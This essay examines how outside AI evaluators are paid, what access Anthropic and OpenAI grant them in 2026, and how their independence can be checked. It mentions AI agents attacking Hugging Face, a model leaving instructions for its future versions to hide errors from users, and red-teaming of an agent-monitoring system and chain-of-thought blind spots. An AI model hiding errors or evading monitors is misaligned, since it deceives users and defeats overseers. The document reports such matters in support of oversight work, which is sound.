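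Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Reputation probably works best as a check on assessors when their mistakes come to light. A company that goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit embarrasses its auditor. But if an AI evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability and nobody happens to use it, the evaluator's reputation doesn't suffer. The evaluator may also escape blame when a model does cause harm, because the developer may have changed the model after the test.

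### Other ways to pay an assessor

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the audit's result, but they think this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They call for progress towards other payment arrangements by the end of 2026. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

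Developers could pay into a shared fund instead of paying assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company. At $1 million each, $10 million would pay for ten AAL-2 audits.

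A voluntary fund is weak because its contributors can leave. If the fund sent a strict assessor to a large contributor, that company could threaten to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, but the Forum's members are the companies that the assessors would examine. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, though the companies would probably still lobby over who ran the fund.

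A third party could also assign assessors, whoever pays them. This stops developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, but it could waste much of the time available. A team of biologists might have to examine a model whose main danger is cyberattacks, and a new team would need weeks to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields where assessors must learn a lot about each client. There are also so few qualified AI evaluators that a random draw might often be between only two or three. Developers would have reasonable security concerns about admitting people they had not vetted, but letting developers reject assessors would restore some of the choice that assignment was meant to remove.

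Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That reason weakens when the possible harm is much larger than the policy's limit. If an insurer covers a developer for $500 million and the developer's model causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays for 1% of the harm, so it would have little reason to pay for an audit of the worst risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that the risks from AI could be global and affect many parts of the economy at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They think strong liability laws are needed before insurance can work well.

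Philanthropic donors can pay evaluators without asking developers for anything. Koivula and Tlaie consider this money too unpredictable and limited to support a large system of assessment. Donors can also have ties to the industry, and their interests affect which dangers receive attention. An evaluator that depends on a donor worried about rogue AI may have little money to test whether chatbots harm teenagers.

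Public funding would let assessors work for the people at risk, and a government could combine it with a legal right of access. But legislators can cut the budget, and officials may want good news about a model that their own departments use or a company they hope to attract. A regulator could instead run a fund that developers had to pay into. This would spare taxpayers, but officials could still influence the assessors.

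Funding assessors through a compulsory levy and having a public body assign them would come closest to the system in Gujarat. But the experiment would support this arrangement only if somebody also repeated a sample of the assessors' work and rewarded accuracy.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

AI evaluators as a group receive a mixture of donations and payments from developers. Individual engagements vary widely.

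METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no payment for its Frontier Risk Report, its reviews of companies' own risk assessments or its tests of what frontier models can do. It lists UK AISI among its funders and earns a small part of its income from advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR uses its free access to developers' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, so losing a developer's goodwill could disrupt all three.

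Transluce, a non-profit research lab, made a similar agreement with OpenAI for a six-week project due to start in early December 2026. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

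Other evaluators are businesses. They include Irregular, which helped run the cybersecurity tests in which models broke into outside systems, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test models' safeguards. Outsiders can rarely compare their fees because the contracts are usually confidential.

A commercial evaluator will find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers and charged them equally would receive 20% of its income from each. It could reduce that share by working for smaller AI companies or in other industries. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that frontier AI might need a higher threshold.

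### What remains when no money changes hands

Even an unpaid evaluator may need the developer's cooperation again. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models.

METR has acknowledged a similar pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option". If companies can leave such a project unannounced, those with the worst results have the most reason to leave, and the published findings may make the industry look safer than it is. METR may have had to offer the option to get companies to take part at all, and readers are better off knowing about it.

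Transluce is in a similar position. It and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating access for the second project while it writes its report on the first. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This should make it harder for OpenAI to restrict the work unnoticed, but Transluce will still have an interest in being invited back.

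Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the organisation must compete on pay for researchers who might otherwise work at frontier companies. These researchers understand the safety arguments they are checking, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An assessor who hopes to work at a company has a reason to avoid offending its managers, even if the assessor's current employer takes no money from it.

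Assessors who used to work for the developer may also own shares in it. Suppose one holds $3 million in shares, and a critical report would reduce the company's value by 1%. Publishing the report would cost the assessor $30,000, even if the evaluation was unpaid. The assessor may be unable to sell the shares first, because several frontier developers are private companies whose shares are hard to trade.

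Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. Many people also own small stakes in AI companies through index funds, but these seem much less worrying because one report would rarely have a noticeable effect on a broad fund.

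## What outside evaluators were allowed to see at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Even an assessor with no money at stake can judge only what the developer lets it see. On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to show outsiders much more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve, and embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October, and OpenAI announced four agreements in November. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to employee-like access, but OpenAI's are much narrower.

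### What an employee can see

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those teams tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme or deceive, and how well it could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. The teams chose their own methods, but each was brought in to assess a particular capability.

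Unlike such a tester, an employee can read the code that runs a test, search old messages for the reason someone dropped the test, and ask a colleague about it the same afternoon. In the invented case of the developer with five faults, the AAL-2 team missed a model variant that appeared in none of the documents. Someone who could read staff messages would have a fair chance of finding it.

A pledge of "employee-like" access is still vague unless it specifies which employees' access evaluators will get, because employees of the same company see different things. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI apparently restricted even its own staff's access to the model most responsible, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

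### METR and Redwood at OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI had tried deeper access before Altman made his pledge. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to stress-test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, Reuters reported. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises.

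The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as it stood on or before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so readers have only OpenAI's account of the newer system.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, METR and Redwood said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent. OpenAI also had a contractual right to have material removed from what the evaluators published. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

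OpenAI had a good reason to keep the long report private, because a detailed account of a monitor's blind spots would help anyone trying to evade it. That reason does not justify hiding that it had made redactions. A note that OpenAI had removed two pages on one part of the system would show readers where the summary was incomplete while giving an attacker very little information.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a separate visit to OpenAI that summer, about the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent six days there trying to understand how the agents had behaved. The original plan was for two days. OpenAI then invited the team back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, because the data behind earlier drafts had limitations.

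OpenAI tripled the evaluators' time when they needed more, which counts in its favour. METR also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But METR had no right to return. If OpenAI had not invited it back, METR would have had to publish conclusions based on the weaker data or publish nothing.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced a scheme that grades its outside evaluators and gives each grade different rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. The expertise includes knowing how a test can go wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. The access should cover the model itself, how Anthropic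 trained it, and how its safeguards work.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

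Suppose an evaluator finds that a model starts giving dangerous biological advice late in long conversations. In the lowest tier, the public would learn this only if Anthropic agreed. In the middle tier, the evaluator could publish the finding and complain if Anthropic cut too much of the evidence. In the top tier, the evaluator could also ask the people who trained the model whether they had seen the problem before, and check their answer against their test results.

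METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so the company has at least specified which employees' access theirs resembles. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

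METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This fixes the main weakness of the summer exercise at OpenAI, because readers will know when METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, even if they can't judge who is right.

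SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Most of Anthropic's partners have much less freedom than METR, and Anthropic decides when to move them to a higher tier.

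Anthropic repeats Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors but concedes it is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison weakens the company's case. He said large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services and he has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his point about numbers is reasonable. Bank examiners also work for an authority with legal powers that METR lacks.

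### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR had seen unpublished material at Anthropic well before October. For its March review of the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

Such reviews can be specific. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for failing to support its conclusion about automated research, and part of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

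METR published two more reviews after the October announcement. The first, on October 20, covered the section of Anthropic's August report on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. The second, on November 5, covered automated research. It alarmed people in the field because it concerned Anthropic's use of AI to develop new models considerably faster, and some called for new regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger thezvi summed up the November review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

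The November review appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, so it is hard to say how much the embedded team contributed. The review does suggest that METR still felt free to criticise Anthropic's methods after embedding a team there. A harder test of that freedom would be a case where METR thought the risk was high and Anthropic planned a release for the following week.

### OpenAI's four agreements

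On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI said it would give assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

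**Apollo** has the most detailed assignment. It will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. This is a realistic worry. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself that advised them to hide errors from users. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

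- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

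Conversations with staff follow stricter rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said. The rule usefully keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement whenever the only other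 evidence is outside Apollo's access.

METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run and the agreed access. It would need OpenAI's consent to examine another run, even if it suspected the same fault there. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. The two have agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

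**Transluce**'s review covers OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It will also see safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It can ask for more as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The first assessment leaves out how test results inform decisions to release a model, which matters a great deal for judging how deeply a model is verified. A follow-up planned for 2027 would cover this and last about eight weeks.

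**Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and will publish some of its findings. This looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

### Who controls the terms

The table compares the arrangements whose terms are best known. "Unclear" means the published accounts cited above give no firm answer.

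| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) | METR at OpenAI (November) | Transluce at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Unclear; covered the monitoring system only | Anthropic, which excluded three categories from a broad remit | Both sides, as four claims about agreed models and periods | Both sides, though METR had proposed more; METR sets priorities within one run | Both sides; covers one group of tests |
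| Who can widen it? | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Both sides must agree | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests |
| Length | Three weeks | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share as they would with a colleague | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context |
| Redaction right | Yes; evaluators could not disclose redactions | Yes, in narrow, predefined categories; METR can object publicly | Yes, for confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | Unclear | Yes, for non-public information; no publication about internal-only models |
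| Who settles disputes? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI staff, then its executives and a board committee |
| Can the evaluator delay a release? | No such power announced | No such power announced | No such power announced | No such power announced | No such power announced |

Transluce comes closest to being able to delay a release. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release, and it can take disagreements about access or redactions to the same committee. A serious finding could therefore stop a launch, but only if the committee agreed.

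The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because a model can do harm before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed badly on an unreleased model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not. Transluce can still tell readers whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's terms improved in one respect between the summer and November. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, but Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. OpenAI may be showing outsiders more than Anthropic does in some areas, since its list of shared resources includes source code and Anthropic normally withholds model architecture. The main difference is that METR's staff at Anthropic can usually follow a lead by asking a colleague,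 while OpenAI's assessors will often have to ask the company for permission.

### The complaint that OpenAI broke its pledge

Many AI safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

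thezvi welcomed the agreements, which nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, but listed similar gaps and added another. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find the tests excellent without learning whether anyone had read the results before approving a release. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he considered the agreements reasonable as a first step. Transluce's own announcement describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

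OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practice. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

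The lack of a standard explains why the terms vary, but not why they fall short of the pledge. Altman's comparison was with OpenAI's employees, and anyone can check the terms against that. Anthropic had also announced something close to employee-like access a month earlier, without waiting for a standard. There was also a draft to work from, METR's October 14 proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's terms partly meet the call for openness, but interviews are far from private if Apollo must tell the company before talking to someone not on the list.

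A better defence would be that these are pilots, and that six weeks of limited access may be a sensible way to find out what goes wrong before letting evaluators read everything. This will be easier to accept if the 2027 assessment of Transluce's subject is as broad as OpenAI has suggested, and if METR carries out the second assessment it has agreed to in principle.

### Three dismissals

Before OpenAI announced the agreements, it dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to a post by thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The post gives no details of what they shared and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

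The three researchers have publicly criticised how OpenAI treats outside assessors. They see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

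These accounts don't contradict each other, because someone can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that it is too strict. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a real secret or punishing the researchers for being candid.

The dismissals could affect the assessments either way. After three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outsiders, an engineer who considers telling Apollo about a problem is safest saying only what the company has clearly approved, even if the agreement permits more. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Anthropic's employees have more reassurance because they were told to treat METR's team like colleagues, although nobody has yet reported a case that tested this instruction.

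### How much secrecy is justified

Days before Anthropic announced its scheme, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. The companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

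The fear that information will reach rivals has some basis, because METR works with several competing developers. A researcher who learned an efficient training method at Anthropic would still know it when discussing an experiment at OpenAI. As a precaution, Anthropic separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The team has also signed binding agreements.

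METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes further controls. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials and can use most services only from approved devices. Researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. The access key that attackers stole from METR in March worked only for public models. Keeping the devices on OpenAI's premises removed much of the risk of a leak from METR's own systems.

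Evaluators also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "privacy problem" when one party needs information that the other wants to keep private, and a "mutual privacy problem" when this is true of both. For example, checking whether a model saw an evaluator's test questions during training requires comparing the questions with the training data. The evaluator won't share the questions because the developer might train on them, and the developer won't share the data. An embedded evaluator can run the comparison inside the company, but the company then has to trust the evaluator not to take any data away, and the evaluator has to trust that nobody copies the questions.

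The evaluator also needs some assurance that the information it receives is accurate. Working on site helps, because an evaluator who can query the records directly doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

Redactions seem to have done little damage so far. METR said of both its investigation at OpenAI and its Frontier Risk Report on four companies that, except where noted, readers were not missing anything important to its conclusions. This is METR's own judgement, and METR needs good relations with the companies, but it didn't have to make the statement, which a former employee could contradict.

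Limits on what evaluators can see are harder to defend than limits on what they can publish. An evaluator can still take a redacted fact into account, but may reach the wrong conclusion if it never sees the fact. Architecture is the difficult case because much of today's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an assessor who knew nothing of the design might overestimate how well the monitoring works. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. This exception is sensible, but it requires Anthropic to recognise which details matter to somebody else's assessment.

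The concern about secrets justifies using secure devices and separate teams, and keeping commercial details and exploitable weaknesses out of public reports. It is a much weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor may speak to, since the same confidentiality agreement can cover those conversations. It does not justify hiding the fact that something was redacted.

The companies' other worry is delay. Both present outside evaluators as a way to make development safer without slowing it, and nothing in these arrangements lets an evaluator hold up a release. The arrangements do take up staff time, for example when employees have to escort visitors. No one has published an estimate of how much, but with two visitors at OpenAI in the summer and six at Anthropic, it can hardly be a lot for companies that employ thousands.

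### Google, Meta and xAI

For the Frontier Risk Report, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, Google and Meta gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models. This was more access to unreleased models than many pre-release tests have allowed, but the exercise lasted only a month.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the White House Accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Google, Meta and xAI also signed it, but by early December none of the three appeared to have announced embedded evaluators, and xAI had not taken part in METR's exercise.

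## How independence is checked

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR reported that the field has no uniform rules for such work. A signatory could therefore call almost any outside firm independent. Someone can check an assessor's independence by examining its structure, its conduct or its results. Structure covers who owns the assessor, who pays it and where its staff have worked. Conduct covers what happened when the assessor and the company disagreed. To check results, a second team repeats part of the work and compares the answers.

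Any one of these checks can miss a problem that another would catch. An evaluator could be structurally independent, taking no money from a developer and employing nobody who has worked there, yet move its worst finding to an appendix after a manager at the developer phones to complain about a draft. Only a record of the drafts and the call would reveal the pressure. If nobody applied pressure but the evaluator's software miscounted the model's refusals, the accounts and drafts would look fine, and someone would have to rerun the test to find the mistake.

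### Ownership, money and past jobs

A structural check relies on documents such as the assessor's accounts, its contract with the developer, and its staff's job histories and shareholdings. The checker compares them with written limits. This is fairly cheap, and the checker can do it before the assessment starts without seeing anything secret about the model.

Limits on fees address dependence on one client. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income. Cooling-off periods address dependence on one employer by making people wait before they move between a company and its assessor. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions, because an auditor may favour a former employer as well as a future one. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop for the auditor who will accept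 the weakest contract. Koivula and Tlaie would also require each assessor to leave a company after a set period, as UK rules do for listed companies.

Such limits can exclude the people who know most. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. If AI evaluators instead had to wait 48 months after leaving a developer, a rule applied in December 2026 would exclude anyone who had worked at one since December 2022. That would probably rule out most people with inside experience of how companies build current models. Requiring evaluators to disclose jobs from the same period would exclude nobody, and readers could decide how much a past job mattered.

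Accreditation combines several structural checks with a test of competence. An accreditation body examines an assessor against a published standard before approving it, and can withdraw the approval later. Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with basic criteria, such as a record of red-teaming and good internal security, and later leaving the vetting to recognised accreditation bodies. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for particular specialties, so a firm might qualify to assess biological risks but not the security of a data centre.

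Koivula and Tlaie take Germany's TÜV inspection organisations as their model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Industry had created its own inspector, which might count against the association in a strict structural check. But as the insurer, the association presumably stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. A fund that AI developers paid into would lack this incentive unless it also covered some of the harm their models caused.

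No public body appears to accredit frontier AI evaluators yet. California's criteria for verifiers are not due until 2028. The EU's Code of Practice calls for qualified independent evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what "qualified" and "independent" should mean.

### The AEF-1 standard

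In the meantime, evaluators have written their own standard. On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

The table covers the clauses on independence that Bak-Coleman criticises, and the gaps he finds in them.

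| Clause | What it requires or asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Shares held by a brother or sister; donors' stakes in AI companies |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | Nothing, if the evaluator answers honestly, but disclosure does not prevent the arrangement |
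| 2.4(5) | Whether any evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

The last gap has already mattered. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the people who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the person did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. The problem is the checklist question, which lets an evaluator give a reassuring answer when readers should be worried.

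He also points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not show the earlier job, so readers can't take it into account. The Forum could fix this by asking about connections from the past few years and any current job talks. The earlier job does not suggest that the researcher was biased, and someone who has just left a company may be unusually well placed to criticise it.

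Competitor ownership is more complicated. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An assessor with a tie to a competitor might be too harsh, whereas the usual worry is that assessors will be too lenient. It might also pass on what it learns. If an expert has a tie to a company whose product competes with one under discussion, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let the expert join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, Goodfire could contribute its analysis while another organisation wrote the conclusions.

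Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, while medical journal editors use a policy of about a page. His criticism is persuasive on past jobs and pending offers, which other fields have addressed for years. It is less fair if he expects a disclosure form to stop evaluators from hoping to be invited back. Disclosure can make readers aware of that pressure, but only a guaranteed right of access or a different way of assigning evaluators would reduce it.

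The larger weakness is that evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. AEF-1 specifies what they should disclose but does not make anyone responsible for checking whether their answers are true.

### Pressure and disagreement

Checking conduct means reconstructing how the evaluator and the company treated each other. The checker can compare drafts with the published report, trace what happened to each request for access, and interview people on both sides in private. If a finding disappeared between drafts, the checker asks who removed it and why. A record with no disputes is hard to interpret, because the company may have been helpful or the evaluator may have been timid. For this reason, the 2011 guidance for American banks called for checking whether validators had got a model changed.

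In older industries, regulators can back such checks with legal force. The FAA can seek penalties against a manufacturer that interferes with employees who make findings on the agency's behalf. Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspector who meets resistance can turn to the commission, which has power over the plant, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can only complain to the company or to the public.

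Evaluators have tried to make up for this by agreeing in advance on what they will disclose. In its report, Transluce will list the access requests that OpenAI declined, explain how the refusals affected its conclusions, and describe its working conditions using AEF-1. Transluce also has a standing Independence and Transparency Policy.

A list of declined requests can be informative even without the reasons. Suppose Transluce makes 12 requests and OpenAI declines three. Refusals on unrelated matters may reflect ordinary caution, but if all three concern the same monitoring system, readers will know where the assessment is weakest and have an obvious reason to question OpenAI about that system.

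But the list can make a company look more open than it is. An evaluator that expects a refusal may not ask, or the two sides may settle the matter in a conversation that neither counts as a request. Transluce could reduce this problem if, before the pilot starts, it wrote down everything it wants, and then published that record with the results. The six weeks began in early December 2026, so nobody can yet judge how well the promise works.

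The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, asks companies for more than disclosure. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit if companies accepted its terms. The letter sets five conditions:

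1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and any redaction process should have a time limit.
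4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

A structural check could confirm most of the first condition from accounts and contracts. The fourth is much harder, because a company can punish an evaluator without leaving evidence. It can leave the evaluator out of its next model's assessment and say that it wanted different expertise. Showing retaliation would require comparing how the company treated its critics and its more agreeable evaluators over several projects, and few evaluators have worked with one company often enough for that.

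### Where to report interference

An evaluator under pressure also needs somewhere to report it. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting attempted interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. No such channel appears to exist for AI evaluators. California's protection for developers' own employees may do little for outside evaluators from METR or Apollo. Transluce can take its disputes with OpenAI to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it would still be appealing to the organisation it is assessing.

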